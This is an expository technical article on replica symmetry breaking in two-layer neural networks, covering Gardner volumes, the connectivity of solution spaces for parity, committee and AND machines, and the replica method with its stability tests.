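# Replica symmetry breaking in multilayer neural networks: how the set of solutions splits, and what that means for training

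## Networks, stored patterns and the volume of solutions

Replica symmetry breaking is a concept from the statistical physics of disordered materials. In neural networks, it describes how similarity varies among the weight settings that fit the same training data. A network with enough adjustable weights has a vast number of these solutions. If any two solutions picked at random are about as similar as any other two, physicists call the network replica symmetric. If the similarity varies from pair to pair even in a very large network, replica symmetry is broken. Physicists have studied networks with hidden layers in these terms since about 1990. Their results bear on which solutions a training algorithm finds, and on whether two networks that give the same answers compute them in the same way.

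### The networks

The building block is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. On its own, such a unit is a perceptron. A two-layer network places $K$ of them, the hidden units, between $N$ inputs and a single output. A fixed rule, the decoder, then turns the $K$ hidden signs into the output:

$$\tau_k = \mathrm{sign}(w_k \cdot \xi_k), \qquad \sigma = F(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K).$$

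Here $w_k$ is the list of weights into hidden unit $k$, $\xi_k$ is the input to that unit, and $F$ is the decoder. Practical networks also adjust the weights between the hidden units and the output. The theory mostly leaves these out because it works in the limit where $N$ is far larger than $K$. Urbanczik (2002) argues in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* that these few extra weights should not play a major role in that limit.

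A tree network divides its $N$ inputs into $K$ groups of $N/K$, and each hidden unit receives only its own group, as in Engel's *Correlation of internal representations in feed-forward neural networks*. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives all $N$ inputs. With 300 inputs and three hidden units, the tree has 300 adjustable weights and the fully connected network has 900. The tree is less realistic but much easier to analyse, because when the inputs are independent, the sums arriving at different hidden units are independent too.

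Three decoders are common in the literature. The committee machine outputs the majority of the hidden signs, with $K$ odd to avoid ties. The parity machine outputs their product, and the AND machine outputs +1 only if every hidden sign is +1. Three hidden units have eight possible sign patterns. The majority and the product each map four of them to +1, while AND maps one. Changing one hidden sign always reverses the product, but it does not change the majority if all three signs were the same.

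Because several sign patterns give the same output, the hidden units don't all have to be right on every training pattern. In a committee of three, each unit may be wrong on some patterns as long as the other two are right on those. This only helps if the units differ. Urbanczik considers a fully connected committee in which all the weight vectors share a common component. However small that component is, if it stays fixed while the committee grows, the majority vote approaches the output of a single perceptron with the common component as its weights.

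### The storage problem

The standard test for these networks is the storage problem. One draws $P$ input patterns at random, labels each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and looks for weights that reproduce all $P$ labels. The load, $\alpha$, is the number of patterns divided by the number of adjustable weights, so $P/N$ for a tree and $P/(KN)$ for a fully connected network. The capacity is the load above which a large network can almost never reproduce random labels.

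Although memorising random labels has no practical use, one reason to study them is that they contain no rule to discover. A network that fits them does so purely because its architecture leaves enough room, and the capacity measures that room. Random labels also keep the mathematics manageable. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, describes them as the case of extreme noise and notes that the same tools carry over to labels that follow a rule. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, treat both the storage problem and this alternative, the teacher-student setting, in which a second network, the teacher, supplies the labels. There one can ask how well a solution predicts new labels, a question that has no meaning in the storage problem because its labels are random.

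Two solutions of a storage problem agree on the $P$ training patterns but may disagree on any other pattern. In this setting, "the same mapping" therefore means the same outputs on the training patterns. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated for a single unit the probability that a new pattern is ambiguous, meaning that some solutions put it in one class and some in the other. Cover's formula implies that below capacity, in a large system, almost every new random pattern is ambiguous. The probability stays high even at loads where most training sets have no solution.

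### Volume and overlap

For a sign unit only the direction of the weight vector matters, since doubling all the weights changes no output. One can therefore fix its length and treat the possible weight settings as points on a sphere, or on one sphere per hidden unit. The solution space is the set of points that classify all $P$ patterns correctly. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner proposed to measure the fraction of weight space that this set occupies, now known as the Gardner volume:

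$$V = \int d\mu(w) \prod_{\mu=1}^{P} \Theta\big(y^\mu \sigma_w(\xi^\mu)\big).$$

The function $\Theta$ equals 1 if the network's output $\sigma_w(\xi^\mu)$ matches the label $y^\mu$ and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 for solutions and 0 for all other $w$. The measure $d\mu(w)$ is uniform over the spheres and integrates to 1, so $V = 1$ when there are no patterns to fit, and $V$ shrinks as patterns are added.

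The volume gives the amount of solution space but not its arrangement. For that one needs the overlap. Take two solutions $w$ and $w'$ of a single unit with $N$ weights, each of length $\sqrt N$. Their overlap is

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i w'_i ,$$

which is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles. In a network with a hidden layer one compares the weights into corresponding hidden units. Two directions drawn at random from the whole sphere have an overlap very close to 0 when $N$ is large; with 10,000 weights it is usually within 0.02 of zero. An overlap of 0.3 between two random solutions is thus a strong sign that the training patterns have confined them to a particular part of the sphere.

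Urbanczik gives another way to picture $q$, using the average of all solutions to one storage problem, each scaled to length 1. In the replica-symmetric case, the squared length of this average vector is $q$, the overlap of two randomly drawn solutions. A small $q$ means that the solutions point in such varied directions that they nearly cancel when averaged.

### Typical and average

The average of $V$ over all random training sets is easy to calculate, but it cannot be used to find the capacity. Any fixed weight setting reproduces each random label with probability one half, so the average volume is $2^{-P}$ for every architecture, whether the load is below or above the capacity.

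An example with a single unit and two inputs shows how the average volume of solutions can differ from the typical volume. Each weight setting is a direction in the plane, and the solutions for a given labelling, if any, form a wedge. Ten patterns allow $2^{10} = 1024$ labellings, of which 20 have a solution, according to a formula in Cover and Efron (1967), *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*. Together the 20 wedges fill the circle, so the average volume over all labellings is $\frac{1}{1024}$ of the circle. But the other 1004 labellings have no solution, so the solution volume for a labelling picked at random is almost certainly zero.

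The average volume is also misleading below capacity, where solutions do exist. In a toy model, suppose each new pattern multiplies the volume by either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.5, so after ten patterns the average volume is again 1/1024, or about 0.001. A typical run, however, has five factors of each kind, which gives about 0.000006. The average is about 165 times larger because a few rare runs keep a much larger volume. Only one run in 1024 has ten factors of 0.9, yet such runs contribute more than a third of the average. With a hundred patterns, the average is more than $10^{22}$ times the typical value.

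Taking logarithms solves this problem because it turns the product of many random factors into a sum, and the average of a sum is close to its typical value. In the toy model the average logarithm per pattern is $\ln 0.3$, which gives the typical volume, $0.3^{10}$. In the real problem the factors are not independent, but the average logarithm is still close to the typical one. Urbanczik estimates that the variance of $\frac{1}{N}\ln V$ falls off as $1/N$, so one calculation describes nearly every large training set. The average of a logarithm is much harder to compute than the logarithm of an average, and physicists use the replica method to do it. In any finite system, a few training sets also have no solution, and $\ln 0$ is minus infinity. To avoid this, Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, impose a tiny minimum on the volume before they take the logarithm.

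Solutions, like training sets, can be typical. A typical solution is one that a uniform random draw from the solution space almost surely gives. Training does not sample uniformly, so the solutions it finds can be highly atypical. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of the linear classifiers that fit a training set perform almost equally well on new data. They then compared this performance numerically with that of gradient descent, the standard training method, and of a linear program. Over a large range of settings, both methods did better than the typical solution, so they had found rare solutions that an accurate description of nearly all solutions does not capture. The labels in this work follow a noisy signal, and the proof covers only small loads.

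### A single unit: one convex piece

The solution space of the perceptron is convex. Each pattern restricts the weights to the half of the sphere on which the weighted sum has the right sign, and the solution space is the intersection of these $P$ half-spheres. If two weight vectors both give a sum of the right sign on some pattern, so does every mixture of the two. One can therefore move continuously between any two solutions without making an error.

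The argument also holds with a safety margin $\kappa$, which requires the weighted sum, divided by $\sqrt N$, to have the right sign and a size of at least $\kappa$. A mixture of two solutions still meets this requirement. The mixture is shorter than $\sqrt N$, and stretching it back to that length only increases its margin. A negative margin tolerates small errors, but the stretching enlarges them and may push them past the limit. Malatesta explains that each pattern then removes a cap from the sphere, leaving a region that is not convex and can split into disconnected pieces. Restricting each weight to +1 or −1 also destroys convexity, at any margin. The solution space can therefore be complicated even without a hidden layer, though not for a perceptron with continuous weights and a non-negative margin.

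Its capacity at zero margin follows from counting. Let $C(P,N)$ be the number of labellings of $P$ patterns that a unit with $N$ weights can produce, with the patterns in general position (no $N$ of them linearly dependent). The solution regions of these labellings tile the sphere. A new pattern adds a plane through the centre. If the plane cuts a region in two, both labels are possible for the new pattern; if it misses the region, only one is. The cut regions correspond to the labellings that are possible in one dimension fewer, which gives

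$$C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N-1), \qquad C(P,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{i}.$$

Dividing by $2^P$ gives the probability that a random labelling has a solution. At $P = 2N$ this probability is exactly one half, for any $N$. With ten weights it falls gradually, from 91% at a load of 1.5 to 3% at a load of 3. With a hundred weights it falls from more than 99.99% to less than one in a million between the same two loads. In the limit of large $N$ the curve becomes a step at $\alpha = 2$, which Cover described as a capacity of two patterns per variable weight.

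Gardner's volume calculation is longer than the counting argument and gives the same capacity, but it also shows how the solution space shrinks as the load grows. At a load of 0.1, the overlap $q$ of two typical solutions is only about 0.06. The overlap rises with the load and reaches 1 at the capacity, where the space has shrunk to a point. Requiring a margin lowers the capacity; by Gardner's formula, $\kappa = 1$ lowers it from 2 to about 0.52. Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved the formula for non-negative margins, and the central step of their proof depends on convexity. The counting argument is more elementary, but the volume calculation is the one that physicists could adapt to networks with hidden units.

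### Adding a hidden layer

With a hidden layer, a single pattern no longer restricts the weights to a half-space. In a committee of three hidden units, one solution for a pattern with label +1 might produce the weighted sums (1, 1, −3) at the hidden units, and another (−3, 1, 1). Both have a majority of positive signs, but the point halfway between them has the sums (−1, 1, −1), which give the wrong output. The set of solutions is therefore not convex, although a path within it still connects these two solutions if the third sum rises above zero before the first one falls.

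In a parity machine with two hidden units, one stored pattern is enough to split the solution space in two. The label +1 requires the hidden units' input sums to be both positive or both negative. Any continuous path from one arrangement to the other either changes one sign before the other, which makes the label −1, or passes through a point where both sums are exactly zero and neither has a sign.

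A real storage problem imposes many such conditions at once. In *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, Monasson and Zecchina divide the Gardner volume into convex parts, one for each way the hidden units can respond to the whole training set. The question is whether these parts join into one region or separate into many as the load grows, and whether two solutions drawn at random still have one predictable overlap.

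## How hidden-unit patterns divide the solution space

### The table of hidden signs

Take one solution and run the whole training set through it. Each of the $K$ hidden units gives a sign on each of the $P$ patterns, and these signs fill a table with $K$ rows and $P$ columns. Cocco, Monasson and Zecchina, in *Analytical and Numerical Study of Internal Representations in Multilayer Neural Networks*, call this table the internal representation of the training set. Here is one for three hidden units and four patterns, with the labels underneath:

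| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | + | + | − | − |
| Unit 2 | + | − | − | + |
| Unit 3 | + | + | + | + |
| Label | + | − | + | − |

A parity machine with this table classifies all four patterns correctly, because the signs in each column multiply to the label. A committee with the same table classifies only the first pattern correctly. The decoder, which is applied to each column separately, therefore determines which tables are allowed.

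The solutions that share a table form a cell. Each row of the table lists the signs that one hidden unit must output, so finding weights for that unit is an ordinary perceptron problem with the row in place of the labels. The suitable weights therefore form a convex set. A cell consists of all combinations of suitable weights for the $K$ units, so it is convex too. Some cells are empty because no weights produce one of the required rows. For example, if a unit's input on pattern 3 is the sum of its inputs on patterns 1 and 2, the unit can't output +, +, −.

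Cells do not overlap, since a solution has only one table. The Gardner volume is therefore the sum of the cell volumes,

$$V = \sum_{T} V_{T},$$

where $T$ runs over all tables that the decoder allows.

Cocco and colleagues listed every cell of small parity machines whose weights could only be +1 or −1. For each of three hidden units, they grouped all the weight settings by the row of outputs they produce. They then paired each row from the first unit with each row from the second. The two rows and the labels determine the third row, so they only had to look up whether the third unit could produce it. The number of solutions in a cell is the product of the three group sizes. With 33 inputs, they had to sort 2,048 settings per unit, compared with more than eight billion for the whole network.

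With continuous weights, neighboring cells meet where a hidden unit's weighted sum is zero. These borders have no volume, but they affect whether one can move between cells without making an error. A sensible rule is to count a border point as a solution if the network's output is correct for either sign of that unit.

### One pattern and three hidden units

Suppose there is a single pattern, with label +1. The table then has one column and eight possible fillings. We can picture these as the corners of a cube, where each edge joins two fillings that differ in one sign. Each of the eight corresponding cells takes up one eighth of the weight space.

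Parity allows the patterns (+,+,+), (+,−,−), (−,+,−) and (−,−,+). Any two of these differ in two signs, so no edge joins them. As in the parity machine with two hidden units, no path can change both signs without leaving the solution space, so the space consists of four separate pieces.

The majority rule also allows four corners: (+,+,+), (+,+,−), (+,−,+) and (−,+,+). But each of the last three differs from (+,+,+) in only one sign. From (+,+,−), one can reach (+,+,+) by raising the third unit's sum through zero while the other two units keep the majority. Lowering the first or second unit's sum through zero then leads to one of the remaining cells, so all four cells form a single connected piece.

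A component is a maximal connected piece of the solution space. In this example the parity machine has four components and the committee has one, although both have four cells of the same size.

### Why parity cells never join

The result for parity holds for any number of hidden units and patterns. If two tables differ in a single entry, their products in that entry's column have opposite signs, so at most one of the tables can give the right label. Monasson and Zecchina conclude that two neighbouring cells can't both contain solutions, and that each component is exactly one cell.

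Along any path that stays within the solution space, no hidden sum can reach zero on any training pattern, because the output would then depend on the undecided sign. The sums therefore all keep their signs, and the table never changes. This is a complete proof for every training set, and for fully connected networks as well as trees.

Whether a path can go from (+,+) to (−,−) without an error depends on the sign assigned to a sum of zero. *Neural Synchronization and Cryptography* (2007) studies parity machines with integer weights, where sums of exactly zero do occur, and assigns them the sign −1. With continuous weights, that convention would allow an error-free path through a point where both sums are zero. Such points have no volume, and almost any small disturbance of the path would produce an error.

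### When cells join

The parity argument fails for the committee because changing one hidden sign often leaves the majority intact, so neighbouring cells can both contain solutions. When they do, the cells are always connected, because a straight line from a solution in one to a solution in the other changes only the sign in which the cells differ. Monasson and Zecchina note that a component of the committee's solution space may therefore include several cells, but they do not say how many.

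At low loads, all solutions lie in a single connected component. In either architecture, a hidden unit reaches the perceptron's capacity of two patterns per input at a load of $2/K$. Below that load, each unit can by itself label every training pattern correctly. From any solution of the committee, we can move the first unit's weights in a straight line to a fixed setting that does this. By convexity, the unit stays right on every pattern it already labelled correctly, and switches once from wrong to right on each of the others. The committee therefore only gains correct votes along the way and makes no errors. Moving the other units in the same way takes every solution to the same end point, which connects them all.

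This argument requires only that correcting a hidden unit's sign never makes a correct output wrong. That also holds for the AND machine, but not for the parity machine, whose output is the product of the hidden signs and so flips whenever one of them is corrected.

Above a load of $2/K$, the argument no longer applies and the committee may split. *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines* (Monasson and Zecchina, 1995) describes separated components in multilayer networks generally. The room to move between cells also shrinks as the load grows. In a tree committee of three with a single stored pattern, all three hidden units are right in a quarter of the solution space. *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking* (Malzahn and Engel, 1999) calculates that, at capacity, all three are right for only about 14% of the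 patterns. For the other 86%, only two units are right, and neither can change its sign without causing an error.

Still, solutions of a related network have been connected in simulation at a load far above $2/K$. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) studied a tree committee with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden units, each of which outputs its weighted sum if positive and zero otherwise. The researchers trained it by gradient descent at a load of 1.8, compared with a $2/K$ of 0.04. Along a straight line between two of the trained solutions, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) rises well above its usual level. The researchers then let two copies of the network wander from these solutions, penalising them whenever they moved further apart than their closest approach so far. The copies met, and the training error stayed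 at zero throughout. These hidden units have no signs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to cells, and gradient descent may favour solutions that are easier to connect than typical ones.

### The AND machine

Malzahn and Engel argue that the AND machine's solution space is connected up to its capacity, which they calculate as 1.31 for a tree with three hidden units. They reason that the label +1 allows only the hidden-unit pattern (+,+,+), which gives a convex region, and that the label −1 allows everything outside that region, which must also be connected.

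That is correct for each pattern taken alone. But a solution has to satisfy all patterns at once, and the overlap of several connected sets can fall into separate pieces. A small example shows that this can happen in an AND machine. Take two hidden units with two inputs each, so that a single angle describes the weights into each unit. One can choose three patterns with the following effects:

- The first has label +1 and confines both angles to the range from 0° to 180°.
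- The second has label −1 and, within this range, requires at least one of the angles to be below 60°.
- The third also has label −1 and requires at least one of the angles to be above 120°.

No angle can be both below 60° and above 120°, so one unit must have an angle below 60° and the other an angle above 120°. This allows two arrangements, depending on which unit has which angle. No path of solutions connects them, because while one unit's angle crossed the middle range, the other's would have to meet both conditions at once.

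An example with three patterns is weak evidence about large random training sets, where the solution space may well be connected. By the argument above, it almost certainly is connected at loads below $2/K$. Between $2/K$ and capacity, the evidence for connectedness is the pattern-by-pattern reasoning and Malzahn and Engel's finding of no replica symmetry breaking in this machine. They cite a rule of thumb that a disconnected solution space requires replica symmetry breaking. The parity machine violates that rule at low loads, so the absence of symmetry breaking doesn't settle whether the space is connected.

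### How many cells there are

A tree parity machine with three hidden units, 300 inputs and 150 patterns has a load of 0.5 patterns per input. For each pattern, four combinations of hidden-unit signs give the correct parity, so there are $4^{150}$, or about $10^{90}$, allowed tables of signs for the full set of patterns. Monasson and Zecchina find that a network with $K$ hidden units can realise all the allowed tables at loads below $2/K$, which is 0.67 here.

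The network can realise nearly all of the allowed tables. Urbanczik points out that a perceptron can produce every possible row only if there are no more patterns than inputs. Here each hidden unit has 100 inputs and each row has 150 signs, one per pattern, so some rows are impossible. By the perceptron counting formula, a unit fails on about two in every 100,000 rows. A table needs three realisable rows, so on average more than 99.99% of the allowed tables have a non-empty cell. The solution space of this small network therefore has about $10^{90}$ components.

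A committee of the same size has about as many cells, but they all belong to one component, except perhaps in the one training set in 20,000 where some hidden unit could not fit all the labels alone. The AND machine has fewer cells, about $7^{75}$, or $10^{63}$, with 75 labels of each kind, and the same argument joins them into one component. So a huge number of cells does not mean that the solution space is split. As the load increases, more of the allowed tables have empty cells, until no occupied cells are left at capacity.

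### Mirror copies

Some of the parity machine's cells are exact copies of each other. Reversing all the weights into two hidden units flips the sign of both units on every input, so their product stays the same and the network computes the same function. But the signs in two rows of its hidden-unit table have flipped, so the network now lies in another cell, and hence in another component.

With three hidden units, one can reverse the weights of no unit or of any of the three pairs, so the cells come in groups of four with the same shape and volume. In general, $K$ hidden units give $2^{K-1}$ copies of each cell. Any given hidden unit has its weights reversed in half of these copies, so the overlap of two randomly drawn solutions averages exactly zero at every load, even when solutions within one cell are very similar.

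These copies account for only a small part of the splitting. In the example with 150 patterns, treating them as one solution divides the number of cells by four, which leaves more than $10^{89}$.

The committee has no such copies, because reversing a unit's weights reverses its vote. A network with adjustable output weights can compensate for this. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the general rule. If a unit's output changes sign with its input, reversing its incoming and outgoing weights together produces a copy. If its output is the same for an input and its negative, reversing the incoming weights is enough. In a fully connected network, swapping whole hidden units produces further copies.

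### What counts as a different solution

Two networks can fit the same data "differently" by lying in different cells, lying in different components, or computing their answers in different ways. None of these differences reliably indicates the others.

Two committee solutions in neighbouring cells may differ in only one hidden sign on one training pattern, and a tiny change of weights can turn one into the other, so they hardly count as different ways of computing. Two mirror copies of a parity machine lie in different components, with no error-free path between them, yet they give the same output for every possible input. Their hidden units have the same boundaries, with opposite signs on the two sides.

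Solutions in the same cell, however, can compute different functions, even though they agree on every hidden sign for the training patterns. In the parity example, each hidden unit has 150 patterns for 100 inputs, which is below the capacity of a perceptron. So for almost any new random pattern, a typical cell contains some weights that give a hidden unit the sign + and others that give it −. Changing that one sign changes the network's answer. Testing whether two networks compute in the same way therefore requires comparing how their hidden units respond to inputs outside the training set.

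## What replica symmetry breaking says, and what it does not

The solution volume varies so much between training sets that only its average logarithm describes a typical one. The replica method obtains this average from powers of the volume, through the identity

$$\langle \ln V\rangle = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{1}{n}\ln\langle V^n\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over random training sets. The identity holds because $V^n$ is close to $1 + n\ln V$ when $n$ is small.

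In the toy model where each pattern multiplies the volume by 0.9 or 0.1, the effective factor per pattern is $\left[\tfrac12(0.9^n+0.1^n)\right]^{1/n}$. At $n=1$ this is 0.5, the misleading average. It falls to 0.319 at $n=0.1$ and 0.302 at $n=0.01$, and approaches the typical value, 0.3, as $n\to0$. The rare training sets with very large volumes count for less and less as $n$ shrinks.

In the toy model, $n$ can be any number. For a neural network, the average is tractable only when $n$ is a whole number, so physicists derive a formula for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and then insert values near zero.

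### Copies that share a training set

The volume $V$ is the probability that a randomly chosen weight setting fits the training set, so $V^n$ is the probability that $n$ independently chosen settings, called replicas, all fit it. The replicas are independent for a fixed training set, but averaging over training sets couples them because they must all fit the same random patterns.

Take two copies of a single unit with overlap $q$. Both classify a random pattern correctly with probability $\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arccos q\right)$, which is 1/4 at $q=0$, 1/3 at $q=0.5$ and 1/2 at $q=1$. Similar copies therefore succeed together more often, but similar pairs are rare among all pairs. Both effects enter the second moment:

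$$\langle V^2\rangle \approx \int dq\,(1-q^2)^{N/2}\left[\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arccos q\right)\right]^{P}.$$

When $N$ is large, nearly the whole integral comes from the value of $q$ at which the integrand peaks.

With $n$ copies there is an overlap for every pair, and these overlaps form a table $Q$ with ones on the diagonal. The average becomes

$$\langle V^n\rangle \approx \int dQ\,\exp\left\{N\left[\tfrac12\ln\det Q+\alpha\ln G(Q)\right]\right\},$$

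where $G(Q)$ is the probability that all $n$ copies classify one random pattern correctly. The determinant measures how common such a set of overlaps is. The same formula covers a tree network if every hidden unit has the same table $Q$. The decoder affects only $G$.

### One overlap for every pair

Nothing distinguishes one copy from another, so the natural guess is that all the overlaps in $Q$ are equal. This is the replica-symmetric form. For a single unit, Urbanczik derives from it

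$$\frac{1}{N}\langle\ln V\rangle=\min_q\left\{\frac12\left[\frac{q}{1-q}+\ln(1-q)\right]+\alpha\left\langle\ln H\left(-z\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\right)\right\rangle_z\right\},$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $H(x)$ is the probability that such a variable exceeds $x$.

The capacity is $\alpha=2$, which follows from how the two terms behave near $q=1$. The first term grows as $\frac{1}{2(1-q)}$ and the second falls as $-\frac{\alpha}{4(1-q)}$. Below $\alpha=2$ the first term is larger in magnitude, so the minimum of the sum is finite. Above $\alpha=2$ the second is larger, so the sum tends to minus infinity and the volume is zero.

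The formula contains a minimum, although the integral over $Q$ is dominated by a maximum. The number of pairs of copies is $n(n-1)/2$, which is negative for $n$ between 0 and 1. At $n=1$ there are no pairs, so the expression does not depend on $q$. Urbanczik shows that a solution that varies continuously with $n$ must change from a maximum to a minimum as $n$ falls below 1.

### The steps without a proof

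The weakest step is extending the calculation from whole-number $n$ to $n$ near zero. The calculation gives only the leading behaviour of each moment of $V$ for large $N$, and rare training sets can dominate that behaviour at $n=1$ or $n=2$ but be irrelevant near $n=0$. With the exact moments of a finite network, the step would be safe, because $V$ lies between 0 and 1 and its whole-number moments therefore determine its distribution. The form of $Q$ is also a guess, and the calculation takes $N$ to infinity before it takes $n$ to zero, whereas the original problem requires the opposite order.

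Györgyi concedes in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem of the McCulloch-Pitts neuron* that quite a few scientists view the replica method with suspicion, but defends it on the grounds that many simulations supported its predictions and none had outright disproved them at the time. Proofs have since confirmed some of the results, including the single-unit capacity formula. The results for trees that store random labels still rest largely on the replica method and on simulations.

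### Signs that one overlap is not enough

For networks with hidden units, the symmetric form predicts impossibly large capacities. *Broken symmetries in multilayered perceptrons* (Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky, 1992) found that it predicts a capacity growing as $\sqrt K$ for the tree committee, but a rigorous bound by Mitchison and Durbin allows no more than a multiple of $\ln K$. The discrepancy is larger for the parity machine. According to *Statistical mechanics of a multilayered neural network*, its symmetric capacity grows as $K^2$, while the upper bound is $\ln K/\ln 2$.

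The standard test for such a failure comes from the physicists Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless. One makes the equal overlaps in $Q$ slightly unequal and calculates whether equality is still stable. For a single unit the condition for stability is

$$\alpha\,(1-q)^2\left\langle\left[\phi''(h)\right]^2\right\rangle_h<1,\qquad \phi(h)=\ln H\left(\frac{-h}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right),$$

where $h$ is normal with variance $q$. Close to capacity, the half of the patterns with negative $h$ contribute 1 each to the average of $(1-q)^2[\phi'']^2$ and the others contribute nothing. The condition then reads $\alpha/2<1$, so stability ends exactly at the capacity of 2. Gardner and Derrida had calculated that symmetry survives somewhat beyond capacity when the unit needs a safety margin. Gerl and Krey, in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and the Kuhn-Tucker Cavity Method in simple and multilayer Perceptrons*, report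 that this was an integration error, which Bouten later corrected.

*Mean-field theory of learning* derives the de Almeida–Thouless stability condition in a more physical way, by adding one example to the training set and working out how the trained network responds. The tree committee does not satisfy this condition.

A network can pass this test and still break replica symmetry. In a parity machine with three hidden units, the symmetric overlap is $q=0$. If two copies acquire a small overlap $q$ in every hidden unit, their outputs agree slightly more often than chance, by an amount proportional to $q^3$, because the output is a product of three signs. The overlap also reduces the volume available to the copies by an amount proportional to $q^2$, which outweighs the $q^3$ term when $q$ is small. Small changes in $q$ are therefore never favorable, at any load, but a large jump can be.

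Another check on replica symmetry only requires counting equations. In Malzahn and Engel's explanation of the symmetric solution at capacity, the hidden sums are random before training. Where the network gets a pattern wrong, training moves the hidden sums that are easiest to correct just across zero and leaves the others alone. Each sum that ends up at zero is one equation for the weights, and a unit with random inputs can't satisfy more such equations than it has weights. Gerl and Krey use this limit as a criterion for the failure of replica symmetry.

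In a committee of three, for example, exactly two signs are wrong with probability 3/8, which takes one repair, and all three are wrong with probability 1/8, which takes two. On average, each pattern therefore needs 5/8 of a repair. *Storage capacity of correlated perceptrons* gives the replica-symmetric capacities of the committee and parity machines. With those capacities, the repairs add up as follows.

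| Network | Symmetric capacity | Repairs per pattern | Repairs per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single unit | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| AND, K = 3 | 1.31 | 13/16 | 1.06 |
| Committee, K = 3 | 4.02 | 5/8 | 2.5 |
| Parity, K = 3 | 10.37 | 1/2 | 5.2 |

The single unit is exactly at the limit, in agreement with the stability test. The committee and the parity machine are far over it.

Researchers disagree about whether replica symmetry breaks in the AND machine. Malzahn and Engel searched numerically for symmetry breaking and found none. Gerl and Krey concluded that the symmetry does break in an AND machine with two hidden units, as did Wong with a related method. Their evidence is indirect. Two approximations that agree wherever replica symmetry is exact give different capacities here, 1.83 and 1.6 patterns per weight. The count above supports their conclusion, since 1.06 repairs per weight is too many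 for replica symmetry to hold. The excess is small, which may be why the numerical search found the symmetric solution.

### Dividing the copies into groups

Giorgio Parisi found a way to relax the symmetric guess while working on spin glasses, magnetic materials with random interactions. In the simplest version, one-step replica symmetry breaking, one divides the $n$ copies into groups of $m$. Two copies in the same group have overlap $q_1$, and two copies in different groups have a smaller overlap $q_0$. For $n=4$ and $m=2$ the table is

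$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&q_1&q_0&q_0\\ q_1&1&q_0&q_0\\ q_0&q_0&1&q_1\\ q_0&q_0&q_1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The volume formula for a tree then becomes

$$\frac1N\langle\ln V\rangle=\operatorname*{extr}_{q_0,q_1,m}\left\{\frac{q_0}{2D}+\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{D}{1-q_1}+\frac12\ln(1-q_1)+\frac{\alpha}{m}\Big\langle\ln\big\langle\Phi^m\big\rangle_{z}\Big\rangle_{y}\right\},$$

with $D=1-q_1+m(q_1-q_0)$; "extr" means that the expression is stationary in all three parameters. To define $\Phi$, write each hidden sum as $\sqrt{q_0}\,y+\sqrt{q_1-q_0}\,z+\sqrt{1-q_1}\,t$ with three independent normal variables. All solutions share $y$, the solutions in one region share $z$, and $t$ varies from solution to solution. $\Phi$ is the probability, over $t$ alone, that the network's output is correct.

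What do the groups mean for actual solutions? Urbanczik proves, within the replica method, that the overlaps in $Q$ give the distribution of the overlap between two randomly drawn solutions. One counts what fraction of the off-diagonal entries has each value and then takes $n$ to zero. In the symmetric form all entries equal $q$, so every pair of typical solutions has the same overlap. In the one-step form, each copy has $m-1$ partners in its own group out of $n-1$ others. This fraction is 1/3 in the table above and becomes $1-m$ at $n=0$. The distribution is therefore

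$$P(q)=m\,\delta(q-q_0)+(1-m)\,\delta(q-q_1).$$

We can read $m = 0.8$ as a probability, even though a group of 0.8 copies has no literal meaning. Two random solutions have the smaller overlap $q_0$ with probability 0.8 and the larger overlap $q_1$ with probability 0.2. The natural interpretation is that the solution space has several large regions and that two solutions fall in the same one with probability 0.2. Five equal regions would give this probability, since $5\times(1/5)^2=0.2$, but so would one region with 40% of the volume and nine with a fifteenth each. Monasson and Zecchina therefore use $1/(1-m)$ only as a rough estimate of the number of regions.

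Pairs of random solutions can have different overlaps only if the regions are close in size. Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky calculate that the regions' entropies (logarithms of volume) are nearly equal, with a relative difference of order $1/N$. Since the entropies grow in proportion to $N$, the volumes differ by a factor that does not grow with the network. If two regions instead differed by 0.01 in log-volume per weight, then in a network with 10,000 weights one would be $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as large as the other. Nearly every solution would lie in the larger region, and nearly all pairs of random solutions would have the same overlap.

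The sizes also vary from one training set to the next, however large the network. In the symmetric case, all large training sets have the same overlap distribution. Urbanczik notes that this no longer holds once the symmetry breaks, so $m$ describes an average over training sets.

### More than two overlaps

Dividing each group into smaller groups allows three overlaps, and one can repeat the division any number of times. In the limit, the list of overlaps becomes a function $q(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, where a fraction $x$ of all pairs of solutions have an overlap of at most $q(x)$. In the one-step form, $q(x)$ jumps once, from $q_0$ to $q_1$ at $x=m$. In full replica symmetry breaking, $q(x)$ rises continuously over some range, so pairs of solutions have a continuum of overlaps. Because the groups are nested, the two smaller of the three overlaps between any three typical solutions are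 equal.

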